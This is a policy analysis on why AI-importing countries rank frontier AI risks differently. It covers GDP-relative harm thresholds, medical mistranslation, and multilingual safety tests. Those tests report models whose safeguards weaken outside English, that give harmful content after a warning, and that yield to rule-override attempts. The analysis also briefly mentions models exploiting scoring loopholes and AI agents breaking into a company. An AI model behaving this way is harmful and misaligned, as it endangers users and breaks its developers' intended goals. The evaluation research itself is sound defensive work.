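This argument is strongest for a model that has some dangerous ability which its developer considers manageable, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If a test clearly shows that a model cannot help with an attack at all, that result also holds in other regions, because weak defences there make no difference. Some places are also less exposed. A clinic that keeps its records on paper cannot lose them to a cyberattack, although Ireri and colleagues point out that AI can still harm people who are offline, for instance when disinformation written by a chatbot spreads by radio or text message.

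### What happened to the malaria campaign

Ireri and colleagues use the history of malaria to show how a method can work in one place and fail in another. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a global campaign to eradicate the disease, largely through sustained spraying, and varied the plan little between regions. The campaign succeeded in many places but failed in Africa, where malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in 2021. Malaria was not among the top five on any other continent.

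Malaria was the same disease everywhere, but African countries had weaker public health systems and much larger affected areas. The eradication campaign spent money that clinics needed to treat people who were already ill. Some areas might have done better with a less ambitious plan to reduce cases. The planners had generalised from early successes in a narrow range of conditions.

Methods developed elsewhere can work in Africa, even though the malaria campaign failed. Smallpox eradication later succeeded there, partly because health workers in Nigeria had changed the method. When they ran short of vaccine, they vaccinated the people around each outbreak instead of the whole population, and other countries adopted the idea. AI developers have an advantage over the malaria planners because they can correct a faulty model within days if someone notices and reports the fault.

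### Clinics, staff and electricity

African health care lacks many of the conditions that a developer might take for granted. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, according to figures that Ireri and colleagues collected. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Outside health care, fewer than half of Africans have a power supply that works all or most of the time.

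These shortages make it harder to catch an AI system's mistakes. In a well-staffed hospital, a pharmacist may notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose. A nurse working alone has nobody to check with, and may lose access to the patient's records in a power cut. Failures can also spread from one system to another, since a hospital needs electricity, water and a phone network. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend designs that stay safe even when nobody is available to supervise them.

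Health systems are already using frontier models in these conditions. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If those clinics were typical of the region, about 600 would lack reliable electricity, although the organisers may well choose better-equipped ones.

Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa, so a model trained on that data may misjudge which illness is most likely when a patient in Malawi has a fever. Doctors in many African countries also learn from foreign research, but they can adjust to the patients they see. A model may not adjust unless someone retrains it.

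Orembo argues that institutions matter as well as infrastructure. A transparency report can protect people where courts, regulators and journalists act on what it discloses, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak or absent. A developer that follows the same disclosure policy in two countries could therefore leave people in one of them much less protected.

However, the shortages that make mistakes more dangerous also make good tools more valuable, because a patient who would otherwise see nobody may be better off with an imperfect chatbot. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites studies in Kenya in which English-language clinical AI support improved outcomes. It also describes a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme prevented blindness because an existing care network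 made sure patients got treatment. Testing only the software could have shown how well it read the scans, but not whether patients would be treated.

For this reason, the panel wants evaluators to test the model together with its tools, users and surroundings. This would cost more than testing the model once in California, because a clinic in Kigali and a clinic in rural Chad would need separate tests. The paper by Ireri and colleagues is conceptual. It describes plausible routes to disaster but does not document a case in which a frontier model passed its developer's tests and then caused severe harm in Africa.

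### The same loss in three economies

The size of a country's economy also affects which losses count as severe. OpenAI's framework sets the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, as Anthropic's did until early 2026. Ireri and colleagues would replace this with 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. The table applies both thresholds to three countries.

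| | Annual GDP | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | about 24,300% | about $41 million |
| Kenya | $130 billion | about 154% | $6.5 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | about 5.6% | $180 billion |

A $200 billion loss would be very serious for Britain, but Ireri and colleagues expect it could recover. Britain has about $175 billion in foreign reserves, could borrow the remaining $25 billion, and would get some of the money back from insurers. Kenya has about $10 billion in reserves, so the same loss would risk a currency collapse and probably require decades of international help.

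A single disaster would be unlikely to cost Kenya more than it produces in a year, which makes the comparison somewhat artificial but strengthens the case against the developers' figure. An attack that stopped mobile payments across Kenya and cost the country $10 billion would be a national emergency, but that loss would be only a small fraction of OpenAI's economic threshold. For Britain, the relative threshold is $180 billion, close to the developers' figure. That figure therefore works reasonably well for a large, rich economy but badly for most others.

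The relative threshold would mainly affect disasters that destroy livelihoods without killing many people. OpenAI's framework also counts the death or grave injury of thousands, wherever they live, and Ireri and colleagues keep a similar number. They compared it with recent African disasters, such as the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months. They would also count hundreds of deaths or grave injuries if they occurred within a few weeks.

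### Objections to a relative threshold

A relative threshold can be extremely low for small countries. In São Tomé and Príncipe, one large bank fraud could cost $41 million, and in Tuvalu the threshold would be only a few million dollars. Developers usually sell the same model around the world, so if they had to meet every country's threshold, the smallest economy's threshold would in effect apply everywhere. A company might then refuse to sell in small markets, leaving people there without the model's benefits.

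A threshold set as a share of GDP can be too high in large countries. India's GDP is roughly $4 trillion, so its threshold would be about $200 billion, and a disaster that ruined one of its poorer states might not count. The American threshold would be around $1.5 trillion, several times higher than the figure OpenAI uses now. A developer could avoid weakening its current standard by using the lower of the fixed amount and the share of GDP.

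GDP is also a poor measure of what people lose, because it largely misses unpaid work and can undercount informal businesses, which employ many of the people with the least savings. A weaker objection is that the threshold treats a $50 million loss as severe in São Tomé and Príncipe but minor in Kenya. The threshold is meant to identify losses that a country would struggle to recover from, and that depends on the country's resources.

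California's law does not solve the problem either. Its threshold of $1 billion in property damage is well below 5% of Kenya's GDP but exceeds the GDP of São Tomé and Príncipe.

The relative threshold seems more useful for deciding what to test than for automatically blocking a release. Evaluators using it would look at an attack on Kenya's payment system, which they might otherwise ignore because the possible loss was too small. The developer could then decide whether to add a safeguard, warn the Kenyan authorities or delay the release. Ireri and colleagues concede that its exact level is debatable and expect to adjust it if it misses extreme cases.

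Their definition would still exclude many of the harms that importing governments worry about, because it covers only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. They would class 1,000 deaths spread over ten years as a societal effect of AI, for example, because a country has more time to respond. Translation errors that harm one patient at a time would usually fall outside the definition too.

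### When antibiotics become insecticides

The translation error that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI highlighted comes from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), a study of medical translation into Amharic and Tigrinya. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues ran English sentences from public health documents and a Boston hospital's discharge notes through Google Translate, then selected 500 sentences for each language. Native speakers rated the danger of each translation, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

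Google Translate consistently translated antibiotics as insecticide in Tigrinya. In one translation, the hospital had given a patient insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to swallow. Another translation, into Amharic, left out the name of the drug amoxicillin but kept the dose. A third reversed a doctor's instruction not to put weight on an injury. In both languages, more than 17% of the mistranslations in the hospital notes carried a high clinical risk.

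That percentage does not show how often Google Translate gets ordinary medical text wrong. Nigatu and colleagues deliberately included sentences that changed a lot when the software translated them into the other language and back, to study many kinds of error. Google Translate is a dedicated translation tool, so a frontier chatbot might not make the same mistakes.

The study shows that users cannot easily fix the problem themselves. Nigatu and colleagues tried rewording the English sentences and translating them through a related language first. These methods removed some errors but introduced others, and did not make the translations safe when the translation system was weak. A hospital in northern Ethiopia would need a better system or a human translator.

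The developer would also need a way to find out whether the new system was better. *OpenWHO* (2025), a collection of health texts in many languages, addresses a shortage of material for testing translations into languages with little digital text. Until a language has a test, a developer can improve its system's average score without learning whether the system still confuses antibiotics with insecticides in that language.

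### Weak ability and weak safeguards

The antibiotics error is a failure of ability, because the software lacked the right word. A model's safeguards can also fail in a language it handles well. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help with a fraud in English but help with the same one in Hausa. Better language training may fix errors like the antibiotics one without fixing the safeguards.

Weak ability in a language can make a model look safer than it is. If someone asks in Wolof for help with a crime and gets gibberish, the model has not helped, but it has not recognised the danger either. A newer version that writes Wolof well could give usable help. A developer that improves a model's skills in a language therefore has to improve its safeguards in that language at the same time.

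Some research labelled as safety work mainly measures ability. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of "AI safety readiness", based on how much data exists in each language and how well models understand and write it. This is useful to know before testing safeguards, but a high level does not show that a model would refuse a dangerous request.

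Other studies look at refusals directly. *LSR* (2026) compares how models respond to matching harmful requests in English and in West African languages. Refusals were consistently weaker in the West African languages, by amounts that varied with the language. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), native speakers of Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili read the answers of small open-weight models. Some answers repeated themselves or switched language, while others complied with unsafe requests.

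Developers accept that safeguards can weaken outside English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI companies, discusses the problem in connection with weapons and advanced cyberattacks in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The problem affects developers' own priorities as well as those of importing countries, because a safeguard that works only in English would not reliably prevent a catastrophe anywhere.

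### Ten languages, two models

Government institutes have tested safeguards across languages too. In an exercise led by Singapore, bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK helped test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were relevant and not harmful.

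On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to make them ignore their rules. In this category, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

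The amount of training data does not fully explain these results, since there is far more Japanese text online than Kiswahili. The models also did not always score highest in English. On privacy, one scored about 14 percentage points lower in English than in its best language. The choice of model mattered a great deal for Kiswahili speakers too, because the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

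The testers saw failures of both safeguards and ability. In Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and both Chinese languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful information. When asked in Telugu whether a Japanese man was someone's biological parent, a model gave an answer that was partly about the actress Reese Witherspoon. A rating for "acceptable" answers combines relevance and safety, so it cannot fully separate the two kinds of failure.

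Vij and colleagues describe the results as indicative. The institutes mostly ran each test once, and in most languages only a few people checked the answers. Vij and colleagues also found that some questions did not carry over from one country to another. One was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. In Canada, where researchers judged the Cantonese answers, the poem had been out of copyright since 2016, so there was nothing wrong with helping.

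The institutes also compared human ratings with those of an AI model used as a judge, which costs much less. The ratings differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the AI judge detected the warning at the start of an answer but not the harmful content after it. A developer that used only an AI judge might therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work in some languages.

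Kenya took part in the exercise but did not set its agenda. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and led the analysis, and reviewers had to fit failures in Kiswahili into categories that others had chosen. In a separate exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and phishing, which were closer to local concerns such as the mobile-money scams that the UN panel warns about in East Africa.

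Singapore has also tested models for cultural bias. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*, the government and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region in November and December 2024. Participants from nine countries deliberately looked for stereotypes in AI models, in English and in their own languages. A local participant can recognise an insult that a tester in San Francisco would miss. But because participants were trying to find failures, the number they found does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

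### Have newer models closed the gap?

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 date from 2024, so they are now old. In a more recent comparison, *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. They started from scenarios set in particular African countries and used an AI model to help write safe and unsafe requests for each. Native speakers checked that the scenarios were realistic, labelled the requests and reviewed the translations.

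The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models. The safety score measures how well a model handled the requests, and the language score measures how well it wrote its answers.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language, African languages | Language, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
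| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored only about two points lower on safety in the African languages than in English, but almost 13 points lower on language quality. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the same pattern. The other models in the table, all open-weight, had safety gaps of 19 to almost 44 points.

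The scores for the smaller models partly reflect weak ability. Azime and colleagues often saw what they call "incidental non-assistance", where a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was incomplete or incoherent. They warn that tests that count such answers as refusals will overestimate safety.

The top score also warrants caution. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have favoured answers similar to its own, although people checked a sample of its ratings. The ten languages, which do not include Tigrinya, are also relatively well supported, since Azime and colleagues chose them partly for the amount of online material and the availability of qualified reviewers.

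Classifiers that screen requests did worse than the best chatbots. Nearly half of the classifiers in the study scored 53.1% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages, on a measure that penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms. Some mostly missed harmful requests, while others blocked too many harmless ones. Depending on the product, a Yoruba speaker could therefore get less protection or less help.

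The strongest commercial models probably have better safeguards in major African languages than models did two years ago. The size of any improvement is unclear because the Singapore-led exercise and *AfriGuard* used different questions and scoring. *AfriGuard* also came out before some of the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the best results may have improved since. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July 2026 that differences in performance between dominant and underrepresented languages "are not narrowing". This may still be true for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, even if GPT-5.6 Luna handles Swahili well.

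There is less evidence for other importing regions. The Singapore-led exercise covered Telugu and Malay, but with the older models, and it included no Indigenous Latin American language. Peru's health ministry could learn little from a good result in Spanish about how a chatbot responds to a patient who speaks Quechua.

Open-weight models protect a government from losing access, but in *AfriGuard* the small ones had the weakest safeguards in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that after extra training on the team's data, small models properly refused more often and gave fewer incoherent answers. But the results depended on the model and the training method, so a ministry would have to test its own version.

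### Misalignment is not specific to Africa

Ireri and colleagues also concluded that Africa probably does not face its own forms of misalignment, in which a model does not do what people intend. Developers everywhere train models with much the same mathematics and designs, so a model that has learned to exploit loopholes in its scoring can do so in any country. African languages, values and living conditions differ from those in most training data, but Ireri and colleagues treat them as part of the general range of human life, not as the source of a new type of failure.

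They think African conditions are more likely to expose faults that a model already has. Suppose a model learns to plan vaccine deliveries in a country where refrigerators always have power. It might learn to deliver as many doses as possible, which works well there because every dose arrives in good condition. In a country with frequent power cuts, the model could keep sending doses that spoil before anyone can use them. It had the wrong goal from the start, but nobody had a reason to notice in the first country because the doses didn't spoil there.

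This narrows the case for African tests in one respect, because a separate list of African misalignment risks would probably add little. It also gives developers their own reason to test there. A fault that appears during a power cut in Lusaka could later appear after a storm in Texas, and developers would want to find it before either happens.

The conclusion is theoretical, since Ireri and colleagues did not compare how often models misbehave in different regions. Their method for finding severe risks focuses on how AI could worsen existing dangers, such as epidemics or ethnic violence. They acknowledge that it leaves out entirely new kinds of harm.

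## Competing explanations for the difference in priorities

Importing governments have good reasons to worry about deployment, because their hospitals are weak and AI systems support their languages poorly. These reasons do not explain why the same governments write so little about biological weapons or automated AI research, which could also harm their citizens. At least five explanations are possible, and each leads to different predictions.

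| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Tight budgets and the wish to catch up | Poorer governments pay less attention to safety and spend what they have on growth |
| Harms with visible victims | Governments act first on harms that have identifiable victims and fall under an existing law |
| Industry influence | Rules are softer where AI companies lobby or invest |
| Absence from the discussions | Governments that join talks on frontier risk start to write about it |
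| Fear of being shut out | Importers oppose limits on access but may accept limits on developers |

### Tight budgets and the wish to catch up

A government with little money has reason to leave frontier testing to others. Grigorian writes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that high public debt leaves much of the developing world little room for expensive AI policies. The shortage is clear in computer security. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which help organisations contain cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. High-income countries outnumber low-income ones by more than three to one, but that explains only a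 small part of the gap.

The wish to catch up explains what governments choose to buy better than lack of money does. Brazil found money for a supercomputer, and a small testing team would cost far less. *Fixer or Shaper?* (Gheorghe, 2026) reports that the World Bank's latest World Development Report calls AI "a rare path to prosperity" for developing economies. A minister who believes this will see any delay as a loss.

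*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes the same pressure but argues that safety spending pays for itself. Its best example is Costa Rica, where a 2022 ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. It also puts the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but those figures cannot both be right because African countries together produce well over $2 trillion a year. The Costa Rican attack shows how expensive weak security can be, although it happened before today's AI models could have helped the attackers much.

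Income seems to affect what a government can do about a risk more than whether it recognises the risk, so poverty is probably not the main cause of the difference in priorities. The poorest governments do not always pay the least attention to safety. Iluobe and Selvan rated the strategies of Ethiopia and Rwanda well above that of Egypt, which is richer. Argentina is much richer than India, yet its president rejects early regulation while India's guidelines cover loss of control.

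### Optimism in emerging economies

Governments that promote AI may also be following public opinion. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI systems and 84% accepted them, compared with 39% and 65% in advanced economies. The survey counts China as an emerging economy, so these figures compare poorer countries with richer ones rather than importers with developers.

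The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of all respondents, 70% thought regulation was necessary and 76% expected international laws, so trusting AI did not mean opposing rules.

The survey used online panels, which mostly reach people with internet access, who are more likely to live in cities and have more education. In the emerging economies, 80% of respondents used AI regularly and half had some AI training. These figures are unlikely to hold for whole populations. When the Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in 2025, fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

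Online samples probably also make poorer countries look more optimistic than they are. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in many countries, people who use the internet less are more worried about AI. The difference was especially large in Greece, where 52% of those who were online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly.

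Unrepresentative samples limit the 2024 AI Monitor, an online survey by the polling company Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries. In the survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

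Pew's 2025 survey is a better guide to countries where many people are offline. It covered 25 countries, with 28,333 interviews outside the United States. The table shows how people in eight of these countries felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share giving no answer is 100% minus the other shares, so rounding may put it off by about a percentage point.

| | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | No answer | Had heard a lot about AI |
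|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 47% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 18% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 12% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% |

Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, so public concern varies among importing countries. India's level of concern is low partly because a quarter of people there gave no answer. Among those who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, which is still only half the American level.

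The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). In the United States, a separate Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 found that 52% were mainly concerned, up from 37% in 2021.

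Gallup's 2026 results look more positive than Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Gallup also found high levels of worry in Western countries. The difference between the two polls may come largely from their questions. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and in 2025 this was the most common answer in 15 of its 25 countries.

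Public attitudes may also be changing. In 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 rich and emerging economies. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*).

Public opinion is a poor guide to what governments do about frontier risk. South Koreans were the least worried in Pew's 2025 survey, yet their government has one of the few laws with special duties for very large models. Americans were among the most worried, but their government rejected, at the Security Council, international controls. Pew's question was about daily life, so worried respondents may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than pathogens.

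### Harms that existing law can reach

Governments find it easier to act on a harm when its victims can complain and an agency can take the complaint. Indonesia and Malaysia used existing powers to block Grok, and Brazil's electoral court used its existing powers to ban campaign deepfakes. Brazilian journalists and artists could press for payment when Congress debated the AI bill. Nobody can yet identify the people an AI-designed pathogen would kill, so no association lobbies for them.

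The visibility of victims explains much about which harms get priority, but it applies to rich countries too. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Visible victims therefore cannot fully explain why frontier risks get more attention in Brussels or Sacramento than in Accra.

The location of the companies may explain some of the remaining difference in priorities. California can demand documents from developers because many of them have their headquarters there. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case involved a specific victim and a company within reach of the state's courts. Most importing countries would have more trouble bringing such a case, so their officials have less reason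 to write rules for it.

### Industry influence

Some critics of AI companies think the companies talk about future catastrophes to distract governments from harms that are already happening. Others think companies press governments to keep all rules light. Both claims could be true of different companies, but only the second would explain why an importing country leaves frontier risks out of its laws.

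Some evidence points to industry influence in importing countries. The New Delhi declaration favoured voluntary measures, and Brazil's senators relaxed some duties in their bill for the sake of business. Javier Milei offered AI companies limited liability less than a year after OpenAI announced plans for a data center in Argentina.

None of these cases shows that a foreign developer changed a government's position. Brazilian companies also benefit from lighter duties. Milei opposed regulation long before OpenAI took an interest in Argentina, and investors may prefer countries whose governments already agree with them. A better test would compare records of company meetings with successive drafts of a bill.

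Funding is an equally uncertain explanation for the difference in priorities. Google gives money to the Brookings Institution, which published an article in which Wiaterek and colleagues ask developing countries to invest more in safety. Brookings states that donations did not influence the article's findings.

The distraction theory also does not easily explain the positions of Pakistan and Barbados. Neither has a frontier developer to protect, and both raised the loss of human control at the UN in terms that would restrict the companies. Developers' frameworks served as a model for law in the United States and Europe, so developers have clearly had some influence over which severe risks the law covers there, but it is much less clear that they have decided what African or Latin American governments worry about.

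### Who was in the room

Many discussions of frontier risk take place in small groups of rich countries, companies and researchers. Wiaterek and colleagues warn that a few dominant actors could shape safety rules in exclusive forums. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) found that most research on preventing an AI catastrophe dealt with the United States, China and Europe. They pointed to a 2023 recruitment round at Open Philanthropy, then the field's leading funder, which preferred specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy.

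Attending one summit evidently was not enough to give importing governments the developers' priorities. This suggests that absence from such meetings is not the main reason priorities differ. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. A year later, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill without any capability threshold, and in 2026 Nigeria's vice president dismissed "paranoia" about the technology.

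The longer a country takes part in international AI safety work, the more its priorities may shift toward frontier risks. Japan, South Korea and Singapore help run international tests, and their documents cover these risks in more detail. But participation may not explain the difference, because these countries already had the engineers to take part, and governments that already cared about frontier risk were more likely to join. Kenya, by comparison, joined the network of safety institutes with much less technical capacity, and its national strategy still concentrates on jobs, data and the power of platforms.

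Pakistan fits this explanation poorly because it has been less involved in frontier testing than Kenya but has taken a stronger public position on controlling future models. It had a reason to discuss the subject because of its rivalry with a nuclear-armed neighbour, and its membership of the Security Council gave it another forum in which to do so.

### Fear of being shut out

Importing governments may recognise the dangers of frontier models and still distrust the proposed remedies. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that pacing could become "gatekeeping". Global Issues reported that one roundtable at the UN's AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026 would cover access because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. Several events that autumn gave these countries more reason to worry, although the companies and governments involved had security reasons for their actions.

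In October, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a general index of model ability while only selected users had access to it, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic similarly limits Mythos to organisations that pass a check. Early access lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, but it mainly helps the defenders who are given access.

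Suppose Kenya's tax authority is not among the organisations given access to a restricted model. It would still receive fixes to widely used software such as OpenBSD, because the maintainers publish them for everyone. But it could not use the model to search its own tax system for flaws, and nobody abroad is likely to do that for it. Kenyan researchers also could not check the model's safeguards in Kiswahili before other organisations began using it.

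The wait for a comparable model can be short. Google released Gemini 4 Neon to the public three weeks after Carbon took the lead, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall. A three-week wait would make little difference to a farming adviser but could matter a lot to a bank under attack.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Importers could still use Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, but they could not get a newer Anthropic model through the ordinary service or find out when one would arrive, because the date depended on filters that outsiders could not inspect.

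This pause looks more like pacing than gatekeeping because it applies to ordinary customers in Ohio as well as in Ghana, and Anthropic loses sales from it. It would look more like gatekeeping if the company gave new models to selected partners for a long time and nearly all of those partners were in rich countries.

China also moved to restrict exports, after presenting itself as the supplier that shares. On October 16 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. A ministry in Cairo could keep using a restricted Chinese model on the developer's machines but might need Beijing's permission to install it on the ministry's own. Such a requirement would remove much of the independence that made Chinese models attractive.

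The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Still, an importer planning a national health service around the next Chinese model could not know whether the final list would cover it. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies had to register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

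The cryptography findings in December are probably the clearest case of unequal knowledge. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after American officials briefed it.

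A central bank in Brazil or Kenya could learn from the announcement that the companies saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. The announcement did not specify which of the bank's systems used the weak algorithms, which to replace first, or how long it had, whereas Britain could at least ask Washington questions.

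The companies had a strong reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them would also have helped attackers. But that does not explain why only some governments got a briefing.

Anthropic handled another set of findings differently, publishing four papers on November 30 about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that the results did not break the current American standards. Specialists in São Paulo could read the same papers as specialists in Washington, but an importer with no cryptographers of its own would still depend on someone else's judgment.

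The fear of exclusion is therefore reasonable, but these events came too late to explain priorities that governments set years earlier. The African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, and Brazil's Senate passed its bill the same year. Governments had earlier reasons for concern, however. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a rule issued in January 2025 would have capped chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

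Importers also have more suppliers than they used to. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) reports that China, India and the Gulf states are expanding what they offer. This competition should make importers less afraid of being excluded by any one supplier, but China's draft controls show that a new supplier can impose restrictions too. Such restrictions could be especially unwelcome in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, which The News International lists among the places where people put more trust in China to regulate AI.

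Fear of exclusion seems to explain how importers respond to proposed limits on frontier models better than it explains what their own strategies leave out. Pakistan supported limits on developers but objected to gatekeeping, as this explanation predicts. A government that wanted only access would have no reason to support any limit.

### Do importers underrate frontier risk?

All five explanations could be true and importing governments could still be making a mistake. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that these governments should give much more attention to future systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable work. Poverty, armed conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these governments' time and money, and would also make powerful AI more dangerous to them.

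Technology can quickly affect a country that did not build it, as happened in Myanmar. Less than 1% of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44% did by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used social media to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. A government that waited for the harm to appear would have had very little time to prepare.

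The economic part of the argument is that many developing countries rely on cheap labour to attract foreign business, and AI threatens those jobs. Companies in rich countries could bring factory and call centre work home and automate it. The countries that lost the work would also lose export income, while most of the gains would go to the places that own the AI.

Public opinion gives this argument some support. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs than people in middle-income ones. If Abungu and colleagues are right, people are less worried in some of the places that have more to lose. However, African governments already discuss job losses, so they may be more aware of this risk than their voters are.

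The 2024 paper covers six dangers: economic decline, worse armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that acts against human values. Governments in all three importing regions have raised at least some of the first five. The claim that these governments underrate frontier risk is therefore strongest for biological weapons and for loss of control, which few of their documents discuss in any detail.

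The paper's 2024 forecast of highly capable AI within five to ten years also looks cautious now. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete some software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. That is still far from being able to do all economically valuable work, but a government that planned to consider the subject in the 2030s may need to start sooner.

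Importers may have more influence than they think. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether dangerous AI emerges. Some could host data centers that developers use for training. Others have workers who rate models' answers, or companies able to modify open-weight models in dangerous ways. Developing countries have changed international rules before, for instance by arguing that public health should take priority over drug patents.

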